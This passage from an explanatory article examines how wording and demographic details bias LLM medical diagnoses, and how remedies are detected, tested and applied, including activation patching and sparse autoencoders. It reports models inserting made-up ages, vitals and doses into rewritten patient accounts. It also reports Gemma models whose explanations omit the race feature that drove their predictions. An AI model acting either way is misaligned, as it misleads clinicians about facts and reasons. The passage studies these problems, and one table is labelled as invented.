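In one case, rewording a patient's account in clinical terms helped models reach the right diagnosis. The patient, who has frontotemporal dementia, says that he doesn't see "phantoms or spirits that are not there", while the clinician's version says "no hallucinations". Eight of eleven models diagnosed the clinician's version correctly. Given the patient's version, eight of eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The models apparently took his figure of speech as a sign of hallucinations, even though he had denied having them.

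But the rewrites also contained invented details. About a third of the rewrites of patients' accounts gave an exact age that the patient hadn't stated, typically off by eight years. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained a vital sign, test result or dose that wasn't in the original. A doctor who uses such a rewrite should therefore be able to see the original account.

When the models stripped the account down further by filling in a fixed form instead of writing prose, the gap shrank by about as much, but accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with the rewrite. The form had no field for exposures or home remedies, so the models left out facts that can point to a diagnosis.

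### Finding stigmatizing language automatically

A hospital could instead use a model to find judgemental wording before another doctor or model reads the note. In *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes*, Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check 50,000 emergency notes from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and 500 discharge notes from a public database. It flagged 6.5% of the emergency notes and 7.4% of the discharge notes.

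The paper reports that GPT-4 caught 95% of biased notes, but that figure comes from a sample in which GPT-4 had flagged half the notes. The published percentages imply that reviewers agreed with 84 of 100 flags at Mount Sinai and found biased language in 4 of 100 unflagged notes. The table applies those rates to 10,000 ordinary notes.

| | Notes | Actually biased |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 546 |
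| Not flagged | 9,350 | 374 |

GPT-4 would then catch 546 of 920 biased notes, or about 59%. This estimate is rough because the number of missed notes depends on just four charts.

*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a newer detector for stigmatizing wording about addiction. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model (trained it further on examples of this one task), and it classified 97.2% of test notes correctly. Half of the test notes contained stigmatizing language, compared with 0.72% of a full set of 288,130 notes from another hospital system.

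The model's reported F1 score on that set is 0.759, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of stigmatizing notes that the model finds. The reported figure is the average of the score for stigmatizing notes and the score for ordinary ones. The score for ordinary notes must be close to 1 because they are so common, so the score for stigmatizing notes is only about 0.52. If the model found nearly all the stigmatizing notes, almost two in three of its flags were false alarms. A few of those flags may have been correct, since an expert who reviewed 93 apparent false alarms from the original test judged 10 of the notes to be stigmatizing.

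The accuracy of models without such training depends heavily on their settings. Xavier and colleagues tested two small Llama models in 12 configurations on 3,643 notes, and accuracy ranged from 51.9% to 70.2%. Labelling every note neutral would have scored 51.1%. The most accurate configuration found 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged 52.6% of the neutral ones, while the least accurate found only 2% of the stigmatizing notes. Including six labelled examples in the instructions improved accuracy in every configuration and had a larger effect than the randomness setting.

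### Does a flagged phrase lead to a better decision?

Recognising known phrases leads to a better decision only if someone then rewords the note without losing facts and the next reader decides differently because of it. Physicians rated the language of GPT-4's suggested rewordings at about 9.6 out of 10, but none of the three detection studies measured whether rewording a note changed the next reader's decision.

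Some flagged phrases contain essential details. GPT-4 flagged "snorting and injecting heroin to cope with pain" as judgemental, but a doctor needs to know about the heroin and the pain. One of the most common terms in the addiction study is "alcoholic cirrhosis". A writer can replace it with "cirrhosis caused by alcohol", but deleting it would omit the cause of the disease.

A detector of judgemental wording would also miss most of the details that misled readers in earlier experiments, such as "takes ibuprofen" and "recently divorced", because they don't disparage anyone. Even if a hospital removed every stigmatizing phrase from its notes, its doctors could still mistake stomach cancer for an ulcer.

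### Changing the model from inside

Instructions and rewrites change what a model reads, but researchers can also change how it processes the text. A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers before it produces an answer. If some of these numbers represent the patient's sex or race, changing them might change the answer.

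Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used a method called activation patching to look for them in OLMo, a small open model. They had the model read "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" at one layer. They then asked it to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, and replaced the activations for the disease's name at the same layer with the saved ones. They scored each replacement by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

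score = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability that the model writes "Male". If it rises from 0.1 to 0.55, the score is 0.5.

Normally, 6% of the model's invented patients with multiple sclerosis were men. When the researchers patched a middle layer and doubled the strength of the inserted activations, all of them were men. Race was harder to change. It seemed to be spread over more of the model, and patching several neighbouring layers worked better than patching one.

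Patching can also show whether race or sex affects a decision. The researchers took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, removed the words that revealed the patient's sex, and inserted either "male" or "female" activations into the model. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. It predicted this risk about 8 points more often for Black patients than for white ones, though the racial gap varied a lot with the wording of the question.

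To weaken a detail's influence, researchers can compare the activations for two versions of a case. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes the calculation:

v = activations for the original − activations for the altered version

The direction v shows how the model represents the difference between the two. Researchers scale v to length 1 and add α times v to the model's activations, choosing the sign of α that reduces the detail's effect. They try several values of α because a larger shift can remove more bias but may also make the model less accurate.

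### From simple exercises to realistic cases

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried a more precise tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In two small Gemma models, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison.

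Turning this feature up raised the share of patients predicted to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. The models' written reasons never mentioned race. But the researchers chose how far to turn the feature up partly by how many patients the model called belligerent, so these figures are close to a maximum. The feature also responds to violence, so turning it up may have added more than race.

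Switching the feature off worked well in a simple exercise. When one of the models invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. On realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, switching off all the identified race features changed the model's preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. An instruction worked better on these tasks, reducing the racial difference in four of the five, but it overcorrected in the fifth.

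Race may be harder to separate from medical facts in a real note than in an invented one. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of lending, also had trouble isolating race. Shifting a model's activations showed that race affected its credit decisions, but the study found no features for race with sparse autoencoders, perhaps because the information was spread over many features.

Race and sex can each be essential, so erasing them altogether would be a mistake even if it were possible. Ahsan and Wallace therefore want models to ignore race only where it is irrelevant.

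Sakib and colleagues do not choose a detail in advance. Their method compares the answer the model favours at an early layer with the one it favours at the last layer. If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown, the method strengthens it further. If both favour "yes" but the preference has not grown much, the method pushes the model towards "no". If the layers favour different answers, the method leaves the model's answer unchanged.

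The correction fixed 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of right ones wrong. Changing only the patient's gender changed the model's answer about high blood pressure in 53.5% of cases before the correction and 38.0% afterwards. That is an improvement, but a model whose answer depends on gender in more than a third of cases is still unfit to make this decision.

### A doctor and a model together

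Doctors will often see a model's advice before they decide. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports a study in which physicians made less accurate diagnoses when they used an AI tool with built-in bias. Explaining how the tool had reached its predictions did not solve the problem. This makes sense if explanations leave out the detail that influenced the prediction, as the Gemma models' explanations did by never mentioning race.

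Advice can make care more accurate without making it fairer. Suppose doctors working alone make the right decision for 60% of white men and 50% of Black women, and a model's advice raises these figures to 75% and 55%. Both groups get better care, but the gap between them doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. A trial can detect this only if it varies the patient's race and sex and records each doctor's decision before and after the advice.

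A language model giving a second opinion can correct a doctor only when the two make different mistakes. When the distracting feature came early in the vignette, the residents got 39% of cases right and ChatGPT 4.0 got 25%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 46% of cases (0.61 × 0.75). If ChatGPT failed on every case that the residents got wrong, both would be wrong in 61%. In many of those cases, both might name the disease that the feature suggests, and the doctor would take the agreement as confirmation.

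The model is even less independent when it reads the doctor's own note, because it can pick up the doctor's doubts about the patient. Giving the model the test results and the patient's own account would be safer, as would having the doctor write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice. A second model might also help if it has different weaknesses. For instance, reassuring remarks changed Claude Opus 4.6's advice about ketoacidosis but not GPT-5.2's.

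### How to test a remedy

A good test of any of these remedies would have five steps:

1. Write pairs of cases that differ only in a non-essential detail, and have doctors agree on the correct answer in advance.
2. Run the unchanged cases twice, to measure how often the answers change by chance.
3. Add pairs in which the same detail is essential, so that the answer should change.
4. Run everything with and without the remedy, on cases that nobody used to develop it.
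5. Repeat the test on records of real patients whose outcomes are known.

The invented results below show why the third step matters. One remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything about the patient's life, and the other is to tell it to ignore only facts with no medical bearing on the question.

| Correct answers | No remedy | Ignore the patient's life | Ignore only what has no bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
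| Plain case | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| Non-essential detail added | 70% | 73% | 77% |
| Essential detail added | 75% | 50% | 74% |

The first remedy has the smaller gap between the top two rows, 1 point compared with 3. If a test reported only this gap, the first remedy would look better, even though it makes the model worse on plain cases and much worse when the patient can't afford the medicine.

The test also needs enough different cases, since repeated runs can't replace them. Suppose a detail makes the answer worse in 10% of cases and better in 2%. With 100 cases, 10 answers get worse and 2 get better, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With 40 cases, about 4 get worse and 1 gets better, which would happen by chance 38% of the time.

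Using real records brings back the problem that treatment affects outcomes, so researchers should choose outcomes that are hard to dispute, such as a heart attack confirmed by later tests. If a remedy works on these records, the last test is to randomly assign doctors to receive advice from the model with or without the remedy, and count the diagnoses they miss in each group of patients.
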